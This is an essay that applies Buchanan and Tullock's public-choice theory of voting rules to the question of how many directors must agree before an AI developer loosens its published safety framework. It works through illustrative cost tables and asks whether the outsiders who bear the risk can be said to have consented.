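# Who must agree before an AI developer loosens its safety rules: the calculus of consent when outsiders bear the risk

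## How Buchanan and Tullock choose a voting rule

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish safety rules for themselves and sometimes relax one. The company's board votes on the change, but people outside the company, who have no vote, bear much of the risk. How many people should have to agree before such a change takes effect, and who should they be?

A developer usually sets out these rules in a safety framework, a published policy on which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is one. For models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, the company promises filters against dangerous use, controls on who may bypass them, and tighter security. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and has revised it eight times since publishing the first version in September 2023. A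 revision counts as a loosening if it permits something the old text forbade or requires less than the old text did.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule a sensible person would pick for a group he belongs to, before he knows what the group will vote on. The book is the classic treatment of how many people must agree before a group acts, and it helped found public choice, the study of politics with the tools of economics. Its examples are roads, schools and taxes, but a board faces the same question when it decides how to change its safety rules.

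### The cost of being outvoted

Buchanan and Tullock define external costs as the losses a person expects from what others do or decide without his agreement. Economists who wrote about harm to third parties had mostly had private conduct in mind, such as a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, the book's seventh chapter, Buchanan and Tullock point out that a vote can also impose external costs. A taxpayer who loses a vote on a new road still has to pay for it, and this counts as an external cost because he could not stop the decision and cannot claim compensation for it.

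*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, one chapter earlier, gives the formal version. In a group of N people, the decision rule is k, the number who must agree before the group acts. C(k) is the present value of all the costs that one particular member expects the others to impose on him under that rule.

C is highest when k is 1, meaning that any single member can order action in the group's name. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can have his street repaired on request and everyone's property tax covers the bill. The resident gets most of the benefit and pays a small share of the cost, so he orders repairs that are worth less than their price. His neighbours do the same, and the town spends far too much on roads. Giving the power to one named road commissioner would cost the average taxpayer less, because only one person could then spend his money. Buchanan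 and Tullock treat that arrangement as a different model, because their curve covers only rules under which nobody can identify the deciders in advance.

As k rises, fewer decisions go through against a given person's wishes, and C falls. It reaches zero only when k equals N, because only then can he block every decision that would hurt him. Chapter 7 gives the example of many owners drilling into a common oil pool, where each owner's pumping imposes a cost on the others. An owner with newer equipment than the rest may well want the group to limit pumping, but vote against the majority's quota because a different one would suit his wells better. Majority rule leaves him better off than unrestricted pumping would, but he still bears some cost.

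### The cost of getting agreement

Buchanan and Tullock accept that everyone would choose unanimity if C were the only cost. The reason to settle for less is that getting k people to agree takes time and effort, and some bargains are lost along the way. These are decision costs, D(k), and they rise with k.

Chapter 8, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, explains the shape of the curve by starting with two people who trade apples for coconuts. A range of terms would leave both better off, and each wants the terms that favor him most. So each conceals how much he wants the deal and spends effort on holding out. For the pair, this effort is wasted, because whatever one gains by it the other loses.

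A group of 51 that requires unanimity and a group of 100 in which any 51 can decide both need 51 consents. In the first group, a member can demand an outrageous price, and the others must pay it or drop the plan. In the second, they can turn to one of the 49 who are left. As k approaches N, fewer substitutes remain, and at unanimity every voter has a monopoly on his own consent, which the rest need. Each can then hold out for the entire gain from the agreement, though they cannot all get it. When they include the bargains that never happen, Buchanan and Tullock think the cost of reaching a decision "might approach infinity in groups of substantial size". Stopping slightly short of unanimity lowers that cost sharply, as they illustrate with towns where a fifth of the nearby owners must protest to block a zoning exception.

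D also depends on the size and makeup of the group. A majority requires 51 consents among 100 voters and 501 among 1,000, so the same rule has a higher D in a larger group. D is lower when members know one another's tastes, because they bargain less stubbornly than strangers.

The evidence for this is thin. Buchanan and Tullock appeal to everyday experience of committees. The laboratory experiments they cite involve two-person bargains and bear on a different point, that the parties tend to reach an efficient deal. It is plausible that D rises as the rule approaches unanimity, but we cannot tell from the theory how steeply it rises in a given body, such as a board of seven who have worked together for years.

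### The lowest point of the sum

The person choosing a rule picks the k that minimizes the sum of the two costs, C(k) + D(k). At that k, requiring one more person's consent would add as much in bargaining costs as it saves in external costs.

In this example, with numbers chosen only for illustration, ten people vote and k of them must agree. External costs are C = (10 − k)². Bargaining costs are D = k²/4 in one version and four times as high, D = k², in the other.

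| Consents needed (k) | External costs, (10 − k)² | Decision costs, k²/4 | Total | Decision costs, k² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 0.25 | 81.25 | 1 | 82 |
| 4 | 36 | 4 | 40 | 16 | 52 |
| 5 | 25 | 6.25 | 31.25 | 25 | **50** |
| 6 | 16 | 9 | 25 | 36 | 52 |
| 7 | 9 | 12.25 | 21.25 | 49 | 58 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | **20** | 64 | 68 |
| 9 | 1 | 20.25 | 21.25 | 81 | 82 |
| 10 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 100 |

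When bargaining is easy, the best rule requires 8 of 10 to consent, at a total cost of 20. Requiring a ninth would save 3 in external costs but add 4.25 in decision costs. When bargaining is hard, the best rule drops to 5 of 10, at a total cost of 50. The method allows this even though it is less than a majority.

For any curve of the form D = bk², the lowest point lies at k = 10/(1 + b). If bargaining is free, b is zero and the answer is unanimity. Six of ten, the simple majority, comes out best only when b lies between about 0.54 and 0.82; on either side of that band some other rule beats it. (These curves are also kinder to unanimity than the authors would be. A quadratic has no cliff near k = 10, where they expect the holdouts to do their worst.)

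Buchanan and Tullock stress that simple majority therefore has no special standing. The midpoint would matter only if one of the two curves had a sharp kink there, and they leave it to supporters of majority rule to show that one does. They remark that 51 per cent does not look much preferable to 49. They think weaker rules make individual decisions worse, since some of those decisions leave a minority worse off. A group accepts this because getting everyone's agreement every time would be a greater burden.

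### Decisions that can ruin someone, and ordinary ones

The curves differ between kinds of decision, so a sensible person would not want the same k for everything. Buchanan and Tullock argue that this makes it rational to have a constitution, which they define in their preface as a set of rules that people agree on in advance and then act within.

One class of decisions changes or restricts rights, especially property rights, that the community has already defined and accepted. Losing such a vote can severely harm a person, so his external-cost curve stays high under almost every rule and falls only near unanimity. He will accept a lot of bargaining to get something close to a veto, and if he cannot have that, he may prefer the group to stay out of the matter.

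The ten-voter example shows this too. Suppose that C is 100 under every rule short of unanimity and zero at unanimity, and use the higher bargaining cost. Unanimity then has the lowest total cost, at 100. One of ten is next at 101, and seven of ten costs 149. When anything short of a veto gives no protection, the rules between one of ten and unanimity are the worst, because people bear the cost of bargaining and get no safety in return.

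The other class covers most of what governments do, such as schooling, fire hazards, mosquito control and the police. Leaving these to each household is costly and a lost vote is bearable, so the ordinary calculation of the lowest point applies. Buchanan and Tullock allow for more than two classes, since a person might want several rules, depending on which issues he expects to come up. They add that a law that treats everyone alike gives the winners less room to shift costs onto the losers than a law that singles people out, so a person can accept a lower k for general laws. User charges and taxes on those who benefit also make a lower k easier to accept.

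A company's voluntary safety policy gives the public no property right, so loosening it does not strictly fall in Buchanan and Tullock's protected class of decisions about rights. But their reasoning depends on how badly a decision can hurt someone who never agreed to it. By that test, a change that made a catastrophe noticeably more likely would belong with decisions about rights, while a new deadline for a routine report would belong with ordinary decisions such as mosquito control.

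### Wicksell's near-unanimity

Buchanan and Tullock credit the idea of requiring near-unanimity in a legislature to the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who set it out in an 1896 essay known in English as *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1958). Wicksell wanted parliament to approve public spending, and the taxes to pay for it, by unanimous vote. *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2006), a study of how Buchanan and his contemporary Richard Musgrave read the essay, explains that nobody has grounds for complaint if he gets a benefit he thinks is worth at least the price. Wicksell saw that unanimity would be impractical, and he was willing to accept three quarters or seven eighths of the votes.

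Wicksell thought that near-unanimity could also help pass spending plans that could not win even a bare majority under the usual way of raising money. Such plans might pass quickly because their sponsors would have to divide the cost so that almost everyone came out ahead. Buchanan and Tullock conclude more generally that people will entrust more to a group when the rule protects them better from it, at least until bargaining takes too much time and effort.

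Wicksell's scheme also relied on his assumption that parliament would be elected by proportional representation and so would resemble the Swedish population. Approval by seven eighths of such a parliament is some evidence of support among seven eighths of the country. If the members all came from one part of the country, the same requirement would protect only that part.

Not everyone accepts unanimity as the ideal against which to measure other rules. In *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, the political scientist Douglas Rae argues that it is logically unattainable, since any way of making political decisions leaves some people exposed to the authority of others. For example, if nine people want a change and the tenth refuses, his veto protects him but holds the nine to an arrangement they do not want. Buchanan and Tullock have a partial answer, because they count lost bargains, including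 the loss to the nine, as decision costs. But zero external cost under unanimity then means only that nobody suffers from what the group does, and people may still suffer from what it fails to do.

### What the result takes for granted

Buchanan and Tullock assume, while hardly stating it, that everyone who can be hurt has a vote. The person whose losses make up C(k) is himself one of the N, and raising k helps him because the group is then more likely to need his consent, or that of someone in his position. They briefly consider effects on outsiders when they discuss how large a governing unit should be. A family's choices about schooling affect the neighbours, then the town, then faintly a family on the far side of the country. They advise widening the group for as long as the harm to those outside it exceeds the extra decision costs of letting more people in. They also note that anyone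 who can move to another town need never lose more than it costs him to leave.

The calculation also depends on there being a long series of decisions. A person accepts a rule under which he will sometimes lose because he expects to win at other times, and he compares his own gains with his own losses. Buchanan and Tullock therefore don't have to weigh one person's loss against another's gain, which economists of their school were reluctant to do. The approach works less well for a single decision so large that the loser can't recover the loss in later votes.

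Buchanan and Tullock also assume that people choosing a decision rule cannot tell whether it will later help or hurt them, an assumption now called the veil of uncertainty. They compare these people to players who settle the rules of a game before anyone has seen the cards. Because no player knows which rule will favour him, each wants rules that are good for the average player, and a selfish person and a generous one will choose alike. Buchanan and Tullock need this agreement because a group that picks a voting rule must pick it by some rule, and that rule by another, without end. They stop the regress by assuming that everyone consents at the first stage.

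Buchanan and Tullock list six conditions for someone to push successfully for a rule that favours himself. He must (1) foresee the issues that will arise, (2) foresee how at least one of them would be decided under the best general rule, (3) expect to do badly from that decision, (4) know of another rule that would serve him better, (5) gain more from that rule than he loses by it on the other issues, and (6) get general agreement to adopt it. They concede that the first four conditions may often hold, but they think the fifth would take something close to omniscience. The sixth is the main obstacle, but only because they have already given everyone a veto at the founding stage. Without that veto, a person who can see far enough ahead has good reason to write the rules in his own favour.

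Buchanan and Tullock warn that their analysis requires the people who make the constitution to meet as equals, meaning that no visible difference among them offers a basis for a permanent coalition. Where a society is sharply divided by class, race, religion or ethnic group, and one side already has the upper hand when the rules are chosen, they say that their analysis "has little relevance". Acting on economic motives alone, a dominant group already in power would never choose rules that gave the others an equal part. In such a divided society both curves are high, because people fear what a vote may do to them and also find it hard to agree on anything, so in chapter eight Buchanan and Tullock advise deciding fewer things collectively.

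They then caution against overstating the warning. Very different groups can live under one constitution as long as people can move between them, because those who lose now may later be on the winning side. They write that the analysis fails completely only for groups that do not effectively form a "society."

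## What changes when the people harmed have no vote

A board that followed Buchanan and Tullock's method would choose the number of directors who must agree, k, that minimizes C(k) + D(k), counting only the directors' own external costs and decision costs. Harm to anyone outside the company appears in neither term, however large it is.

Buchanan and Tullock came close to this case when they set aside rule by a named person. They remark in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* that someone who expects to be dictator foresees no external costs, but the people he will govern do. A board with sole power over a safety framework is in the dictator's position toward the public. It never needs the consent of people without a vote, so a higher k helps them only if a director happens to object to the change that would harm them.

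### Adding the outside cost

Insiders are the people who have a vote on changing a rule, and outsiders are the people who bear risk from the change but have no vote on it. Suppose that a harmful loosening would affect M outsiders, each with an expected loss of h. Let p(k) be the chance that such a loosening passes when k insiders must agree. The outside cost is M × h × p(k), and the full cost of a rule is

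T(k) = C(k) + D(k) + M × h × p(k).

The new term can be large even when h is tiny. If a loosening causes each of a million people an expected ten-thousandth of a unit of harm, the total expected harm is 100 units.

When outsiders are counted, unanimity no longer brings external costs to zero. C(N) is still zero, but M × h × p(N) remains, because a harmful loosening could win every vote if it saved all the directors money and put the risk on the public.

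Under the formula, requiring one more consent is worthwhile if the fall in C(k), plus M × h times the fall in p(k), exceeds the rise in D(k). The size of the harm therefore matters only if the extra consent changes p(k). If p(k) is the same under every rule, the outside cost is also the same and doesn't affect which k is best, so the prospect of a catastrophe is no reason to prefer a stricter vote.

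How far p(k) falls as k rises depends on how the insiders vote. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies a committee whose n members judge projects separately, and which accepts a project if at least k members approve. Raising the requirement from k to k + 1 stops only the projects that exactly k members support. If each of nine directors backs a harmful change with probability 0.6, exactly five back it about 25 per cent of the time, so requiring six consents instead of five lowers p by about 0.25. Exactly eight back it about 6 per cent of the time, so requiring nine instead of eight lowers p by only about 0.06.

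The full count also requires someone to add up different people's losses, which the original method avoided. A self-interested director has no reason to do this.

### Nine directors

The numbers in this example are hypothetical and don't describe a real company. Nine directors vote on proposals to loosen a safety framework. Half of the proposals are harmful and half are harmless. Each director backs a harmful proposal with probability 0.6 and a harmless one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A harmful change that passes costs outsiders M × h = 100. A harmless change that fails costs the company 20. Reaching a decision costs 2 if five directors must agree, 5 if seven must, and 15 if all nine must.

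The directors impose no costs on one another, so C(k) is zero. The table lists blocked harmless changes separately, although Buchanan and Tullock would count them as decision costs. All costs are averages per proposal.

| Consents needed | Chance a harmful change passes | Chance a harmless change passes | Outside cost | Blocked harmless changes | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
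| 5 of 9 | 0.733 | 0.999 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 2 | 38.7 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.232 | 0.947 | 11.6 | 0.5 | 5 | **17.1** |
| 9 of 9 | 0.010 | 0.387 | 0.5 | 6.1 | 15 | 21.6 |

The outside cost under five of nine is half of 100 × 0.733, since only half of the proposals are harmful. With the outside cost included, seven of nine has the lowest total of the three rules. Directors who leave it out get totals of 2.0, 5.5 and 21.1, so they choose five of nine. Moving to seven would raise their own total by about 3.5 per proposal and lower the outside cost by about 25.

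Seven of nine remains the best of the three rules across a wide range of harm. It beats five once a harmful change does more than about 14 in harm to outsiders, and it beats unanimity until that harm reaches about 141. The table leaves out what the company gains from a harmful loosening. If the company gains 20 each time, the net harm is 80, and seven is still the best of the three.

Two options missing from the table might do better than seven of nine, though. Requiring eight of nine directors to agree costs 5.8 before decision costs, so it beats requiring seven if its decision costs are below about 11.3. A flat ban on loosening, with no vote, costs 10 per proposal, the value of the harmless changes the company gives up. The ban beats seven of nine unless a blocked harmless change costs the company more than about 35.

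Sah and Stiglitz exclude this possibility by assuming that some voting rule always does better than rejecting everything. Buchanan and Tullock do allow for barring the group from deciding a matter at all. The ban seems to have so little downside here partly because outsiders in the example lose nothing when the old rule stays in force.

Sah and Stiglitz's model also helps explain why a company left to itself would pick a lax rule. The best rule in their model requires more consents when the expected loss from bad projects is higher relative to the expected gain from good ones. In the nine-director example, the ratio of loss to gain is 5 with the outsiders' losses included (half of 100 against half of 20) and zero without them. Sah and Stiglitz count only the organization's own profit, so a committee run on their principles would act as if the ratio were zero and require as little agreement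 as possible.

They also prove that a larger committee is more likely to accept any given project if k stays the same. If two directors with the same voting habits join the board of nine and the requirement stays at seven votes, the chance that a harmful loosening passes rises from 0.23 to 0.53. A company could weaken its rule this way without changing the wording, unless the rule states the threshold as a share of the board.

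### When the directors want the same thing

The seven-of-nine rule does well in the table because the directors vote independently. If they always voted alike, perhaps because they own the same shares and rely on the same briefing, either all nine would back a loosening or none would, so the voting rule would make no difference. A harmful loosening would pass with probability 0.6 and a harmless one with probability 0.9.

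| Consents needed | Outside cost | Blocked harmless changes | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 30 | 1 | 2 | **33** |
| 7 of 9 | 30 | 1 | 5 | 36 |
| 9 of 9 | 30 | 1 | 15 | 46 |

Outsiders bear a harm of 30 under every rule, and a stricter rule only makes the meetings longer. Five of nine is the best of the three rules, and letting one director decide would be better still if it lowered decision costs. Buchanan and Tullock grant in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship is the most efficient rule when only decision costs matter, as is the case for a board whose members agree about everything.

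Under a five-of-nine rule, outsiders are better off when the directors vote alike (30) than when they vote independently (36.7). Each director has a 0.6 probability of approving a harmful change, but when they vote independently, the probability that a majority approves it rises to 0.733. Independent voting is better for outsiders only when the board requires at least six votes.

Most boards presumably fall somewhere in between, with directors voting alike on some proposals and independently on the rest. Requiring seven of nine votes is still better than requiring five unless they vote alike on more than about 88 per cent of proposals. But the stricter rule becomes less useful as directors vote alike more often. If they do so half the time, the outside cost under seven of nine is 20.8, compared with 11.6 if they always vote independently.

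In Sah and Stiglitz's model, committee members share the same goal and differ only in judgement. Their votes are independent because each member examines a project alone and passes on only a yes or a no. A board whose members read the same papers and talk before voting votes less independently, even if the talk improves its decisions.

When a member of their committee approves a bad project, he has made a mistake by his own standards, and his colleagues have a reason to catch it. But a director who backs a change that profits the company at the public's expense hasn't made a mistake by his own standards, so adding colleagues who also want the profit will not stop the change.

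One director with different interests can change the result. Suppose eight directors vote alike, as before, while the ninth opposes every harmful loosening and backs a harmless one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Under five or seven of nine, the eight can always outvote him, so the totals stay at 33 and 36. Under unanimity, no harmful change passes, harmless ones pass with probability 0.81, and the total is 16.9. Unanimity goes from the worst of the three rules to the best because the board now has a member who will vote against harming outsiders.

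### Different thresholds for loosening and tightening

Every proposal so far has been to loosen a safety framework. If the same approval threshold applies to every change, it also makes the framework harder to tighten.

Suppose that a new safeguard is worth 100 to outsiders and that each director backs it with probability 0.6, since it has some downside for the company. As before, the proposal passes 73 per cent of the time under five of nine and 23 per cent under seven of nine. The stricter rule therefore spares outsiders an average of about 50 in harm for each harmful loosening proposed, but it also deprives them of about 50 in benefit for each useful tightening proposed. If the two kinds of proposal are equally common, applying the higher threshold to both leaves outsiders no better off on average and makes it harder for the company to reach decisions.

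In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, Rae (1969) separated two ways a vote can disappoint a committee member. The member may support a change that fails (unwanted stability) or oppose one that passes (unwanted change). Rae assumed that members are equally likely to vote yes or no, vote independently, and care equally about every issue. Under these assumptions, the threshold k that gives a typical member the lowest chance of either disappointment is a simple majority. In a committee of five, a member then gets the outcome they voted for 11 times out of 16.

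*Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (Taylor, 1969) proves that simple majority is the only rule with this property when members vote independently and nobody knows their future preferences. This gives majority rule a special standing that Buchanan and Tullock denied it, but only because Rae leaves out decision costs and treats the two disappointments as equally bad.

Neither model includes people without a vote. Rae starts after a community has settled who takes part, and Taylor's theorem concerns a typical member. If we add a non-voter to Rae's committee, the case for majority rule doesn't apply to him. A member gets his way more than half the time because his vote is sometimes decisive. The non-voter's preferences have no connection with the outcome, so he gets his way exactly half the time, whether the rule requires one vote out of nine or all nine.

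An outsider who minds unwanted change more than unwanted stability wants k as high as possible, and one who minds unwanted stability more wants it as low as possible. People exposed to a dangerous technology are likely to mind an unwanted loosening more than the loss of a welcome one, and to mind the rejection of a needed safeguard more than the adoption of an unnecessary one. They would then want the highest k for loosening safety rules and the lowest k for adding safeguards.

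A director who sympathized with the people harmed would not choose either extreme, because his own vote sometimes gets him the result he wants. Rae notes that a conservative might give unwanted change more weight than unwanted stability. On Rae's assumptions, such a member of an N-person board does better by raising the requirement from k votes to k + 1 as long as he weights unwanted change more than k/(N − k) times as heavily as unwanted stability. With nine members, this ratio is 2 at k = 6 and 3.5 at k = 7, so seven of nine is best for someone who thinks an unwanted change is between 2 and 3.5 times as bad as unwanted stability. For proposals to tighten the safety rules, the weights are reversed, and the best rule is three of nine.

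The economist Dennis Mueller objected to all thresholds of half or less because contradictory proposals can both pass. If 40 votes out of 100 are enough, 43 members can raise a tax and 45 others can repeal it. His objection would also cover a rule that lets three directors out of nine change a policy. *The value of formalism* (Dougherty, Edward and Ragan, 2015), which tries to put Buchanan and Tullock's argument into exact mathematics, answers the objection with an example that Rae also uses. Four of the nine justices on the US Supreme Court can take up a case, and the other five cannot reverse that decision because the rule of four applies only to granting review, not to withdrawing it.

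The same device works for a safety framework. On a board of nine where three directors can tighten the framework and seven must agree to loosen it, the six who opposed a new safeguard cannot repeal it on their own. In general, the two thresholds must add up to at least one more than the number of directors, as they do here, or the directors who opposed a change can immediately reverse it.

The need for speed is another reason to require less agreement for tightening safety rules. Rae quotes Rousseau's advice that the more urgent the matter, the smaller the required majority should be. A company that discovers a dangerous capability in a model it has already released may have to add a safeguard within days.

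Setting different thresholds for adding and removing restrictions also has drawbacks. Three directors could impose a pointless restriction that the other six could not remove, so mistaken restrictions would accumulate. Directors who foresee this may write a weaker initial framework. Rae describes a council in which each of three chambers needed a two-thirds majority and all three then had to agree. He says this protected well against doctrinal error, provided the existing doctrine was entirely right.

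Somebody also has to decide which threshold applies to each revision. Many revisions relax one requirement and add another. If the low threshold applied to them, a few directors could attach a token safeguard to a serious loosening and pass both. A safer rule applies the high threshold to any revision that loosens a requirement and lets the board pass the new safeguards separately.

### Opposed groups, mistaken voters and repeated losers

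The outside-cost formula treats the harm per person, h, as fixed. Simulations by Dougherty and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They divide 100 voters into three groups. One tends to lose from a proposal, one tends to gain, and one falls in between. Voters can misjudge their own interests, so each votes on his true gain or loss plus a random error. The external costs count only true losses.

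With a single proposal, changing the number of votes required makes little difference over most of the range. When the groups are evenly balanced, the proposal almost always passes if fewer than 45 votes are enough and almost always fails if more than 55 are necessary. As the requirement rises, external costs therefore stay flat, drop steeply, and then remain near zero. Any requirement above about 60 votes protects a voter as well as unanimity does. A voter in the losing group faces higher costs, but they reach zero at about the same requirement as everyone else's, so he wants much the same rule.

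In another version, the group amends a failed proposal and votes again until it passes. If each new draft is much better for everyone, the typical voter's total cost is lowest when passage requires 95 votes, and the worst-off group's is lowest at 99. If each draft improves less than the one before, those thresholds fall to 82 and 88. They depend heavily on the cost of each voting round, and when Dougherty and colleagues multiply that cost by ten, the best threshold is much lower.

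The case that matters most for outsiders is when each new draft pleases two of the groups more and hurts the remaining group more. External costs then rise as the number of votes required goes from about 40 to 50, contrary to Buchanan and Tullock's curve. This happens because a lax rule lets an early draft pass that does limited damage, while a somewhat stricter rule keeps the process going until a worse draft passes. Dougherty and colleagues conclude that the losing group should prefer a rule that ends the matter quickly or, better, no collective decision at all. Nothing ever passes when more than 50 votes are required, which keeps the group safe, but they still find unanimity a poor choice for it because they count 10,000 rounds of voting as a cost to everyone.

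Something similar could happen on a company's board. To win over the sixth and seventh directors, the sponsors of a loosening might add further relaxations that those two want, which would put more risk on the public. The harm h would then rise with k, and the stricter rule would protect outsiders less than the fall in p(k) alone would. In the nine-director example, if the chances of passing stayed the same but bargaining raised the harm from 100 to about 316, outsiders would be no better off with seven of nine than with five of nine. Bargaining could also reduce the harm, if the last directors to agree demanded safeguards in return.

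Errors weaken the case for very high thresholds too. Dougherty and colleagues assume that one group consistently underrates its gains from proposals. Rules close to unanimity then reject many proposals that would have benefited everyone, because a few mistaken voters can block them. The problem is especially bad when more than 85 of 100 votes are required. In the nine-director example, unanimity likewise blocks 61 per cent of harmless changes, even though each director backs nine out of ten.

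Dougherty and colleagues do not include non-voters. They describe the vote on a single proposal as affecting only the N people who take part. Their losing group is still the closest any of these models comes to a public harmed by what other people agree to. But its members can vote, and when there are 50 of them, they can block any proposal that requires 51 votes.

Kim and Park (2020), in *A model and the behavioral implications of the calculus of consent*, derive both cost curves from the same probabilities. Each of 100 voters supports a proposal with probability one half. The external cost is the expected number of opponents, per voter, when a proposal passes. The decision cost is the expected number of people, per voter, whom the supporters would still have to persuade when it fails. Kim and Park weight the two costs equally, and the sum is lowest when a proposal needs 58 votes to pass.

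Kim and Park then drop the assumption that everyone wins some votes and loses others. In practice, people who lose on one issue often lose on the next. Kim and Park call this clustering of disadvantages and represent it by multiplying external costs by ten, which raises the number of votes the best rule requires from 58 to 64. If people feel losses more strongly than gains, the number rises from 58 to 62.

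Outsiders are the extreme case of clustered disadvantage, since they are on the winning side only by luck. A tenfold increase in external costs raises the threshold by only six votes, because the number of supporters among 100 independent voters is rarely far from 50, and requiring a few more votes blocks nearly every proposal. A higher threshold would not protect outsiders as easily on a board of nine like-minded directors, who tend to vote together. Kim and Park divide all costs among the voters, so people without a vote do not appear in their model either.

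Two other works start from the people affected instead of the people voting. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a person's power over a decision should be in proportion to his stake in it. They accept equal votes as a special case, when everyone's stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a general election. They do not count strong feelings about an issue as a stake. On this principle, people who could die because a company relaxed a safeguard have a claim to some say in the decision, perhaps more than a director whose bonus depends on it.

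*On the Weights of Nations* uses a formal model to study unions such as the European Union, in which each country or district elects a representative who votes on its behalf. The voting rule that most benefits the whole population gives each representative's vote a weight and keeps the status quo unless the weighted votes for change reach a threshold. The weights depend on the size of each population and on how strongly its members' preferences are correlated. The model includes people who take no part in the final vote, but all of them have elected someone who does, whereas the public elects none of a company's directors.

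## Whether outsiders can be said to have agreed

A defender of the company could make a serious case that the public, though it has no vote, agreed to the arrangement in some other way. In *The limits of generality for constitutional design*, Young (2023) connects Buchanan's case for near-unanimous constitutions to Buchanan's 1959 claim that collective action after general agreement is "essentially voluntary action". A taxpayer who accepted majority rule has a weak complaint when he loses a particular vote. If the public had accepted the rule by which a board amends the company's safety framework, it would have an equally weak complaint about a particular loosening.

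### Choosing a rule without knowing one's place

A person consents hypothetically to a rule if he would have accepted it under some stated condition, whether or not anyone asked him. The obvious condition to try here is that he doesn't know his own position. The question is then whether someone who could turn out to be either a director or a member of the public would let five directors out of nine loosen the safety rules.

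His answer depends on how likely he thinks each position is. In the nine-director example, suppose there are a million outsiders and the directors share the company's costs equally.

| Consents needed | Expected cost to each director | Expected cost to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.22 | 0.0000367 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.61 | 0.0000116 |
| 9 of 9 | 2.35 | 0.0000005 |

The imagined agreement depends on the chance the theorist assumes a person has of being a director. If he is equally likely to take any of the 1,000,009 places, he expects to bear the total cost divided by the number of places. He therefore wants the lowest total and picks seven of nine, the same rule as in the full count. If he has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a director, he picks five of nine, because a director has over 15,000 times as much at stake as an outsider in the choice between those two rules.

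An essay in Liberty Matters (2013) compares Buchanan with the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance that hid their own characteristics from them. Someone who only imagines not knowing his place can stop imagining, see that the rule hurts him, and refuse. Rawls's exercise may therefore show that a rule is fair, but it doesn't show that anyone agreed to it. Buchanan and Tullock avoid this problem without a veil because their voter really is uncertain about his place.

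Almost nobody in the general public will ever sit on the board of a leading AI developer, and people know this. Directors know their position too. Outsiders and directors would therefore choose different rules from the three in the table, since an outsider would want nine of nine and a director would want five of nine.

A catastrophe could kill the directors too, which gives them some reason for caution, but probably not enough. A small increase in a shared danger harms a director about as much as it harms anyone else, while he splits the gain with only eight colleagues. In the example, when a harmful loosening gains the company 20, each director gains about 2.2 and each outsider loses 0.0001. Subtracting another 0.0001 from a director's gain wouldn't change his vote.

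People who agree to an amendment rule also agree to a text that someone else will interpret. Young compares how two constitutions treat free expression. Iceland's allows restrictions that are "deemed necessary" for certain purposes, while Poland's simply guarantees the freedom. The Icelandic wording gives officials more room to interpret it in ways that suit them. A safety framework that let the board drop a safeguard when "necessary" would give the board the same kind of room.

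### Buchanan's later contract

Buchanan returned to consent in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), which derives a legal order from a contract among people who would otherwise live in anarchy. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he says that once everyone has accepted certain limits at the constitutional stage, it is "inconsistent and self-contradictory" for a person to claim that the authorized decision rules violate his rights merely by operating. This argument would answer the public's complaint if the public had accepted the company's amendment rule at such a stage, but it never did, since the company wrote the rule itself.

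Buchanan knew that nobody alive had signed a social contract. He argued that the contract is implicit and that people continually renegotiate it, which keeps it in line with what each could expect from a fresh bargain. This doesn't help outsiders much, because what a person can expect from a bargain depends on what he can withhold, and a scattered public has little that a developer needs. An arrangement could therefore match the public's expectations while giving it almost nothing.

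Buchanan's wording about third parties is looser than his theory. Econlib's *Limits of Liberty Reading Guide* (2019) points out that he defines cooperative relationships as "necessarily contractual" but later says that people outside a two-party exchange "acquiesce" in it. People may acquiesce because they approve or because they cannot object. A critic writing for Econlib goes further and calls contract theory a "just-so story" that rationalizes the status quo. He says Buchanan freely admitted this in a 1972 essay.

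The tenth chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* sets a more demanding test. Buchanan thinks it obvious that almost any legal order is better than anarchy, and writes that the harder problem is how to change an existing order so that all or substantially all of its members end up better off. Under this test, a company that wanted to loosen its safety rules would have to show that the public would benefit. But the test starts from existing rights, which include the company's freedom to write its own safety rules. A law that took away this freedom would then have to leave the company better off too, perhaps through compensation.

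### Losses from other people's bargains

A company might also say that people in markets impose losses on one another all the time without asking. Brennan (2012), in *Politics-as-exchange and The Calculus of Consent*, agrees that they do. A trader who sets up a hamburger stand next to an existing one reduces its owner's profits, and someone who invents a machine for sharpening pins makes the pin sharpeners' skills worthless. These people didn't choose their losses, though nobody has violated their rights.

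Brennan distinguishes two reasons for valuing exchange. The first, which he associates with the philosopher Robert Nozick, is that the parties act voluntarily. The second, which he associates with Adam Smith, is that a system of exchange makes almost everyone better off over the long run, including most of those who lose from particular deals. The first reason can't justify a loosening to outsiders, because they are not parties to it. The second might, if there were evidence that letting developers relax their own rules leaves nearly everyone better off in the end. But someone who dies in an accident can't recover and gain from other people's competition, as the hamburger seller can after a bad year.

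Brennan's distinction also casts doubt on adding external costs to decision costs as if they were alike. People who take part in a decision accept its bargaining costs voluntarily, but other people impose external costs on them. If coercion is bad in itself, external costs deserve extra weight, and the best rule moves closer to unanimity. In the nine-director example, counting the outsiders' losses at one and a half times their size gives nine of nine the lowest total cost of the three rules, about 21.9 compared with 22.9 for seven of nine.

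An economist might object that people who lose some votes win others, so only their net losses should count. Brennan answers by imagining a community where everyone sometimes steals and is sometimes stolen from. If theft is wrong in itself, the thefts don't cancel out. Outsiders are worse off than these thieves, because they never get to impose costs on the directors.

### A vote for everyone affected

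If the public has not agreed, one remedy is to ask it. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces that principle to the basic democratic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. The political philosopher Archon Fung extends the principle from states to other organizations whose actions regularly or deeply affect people. It would seem to cover a developer whose models could help someone make a biological weapon.

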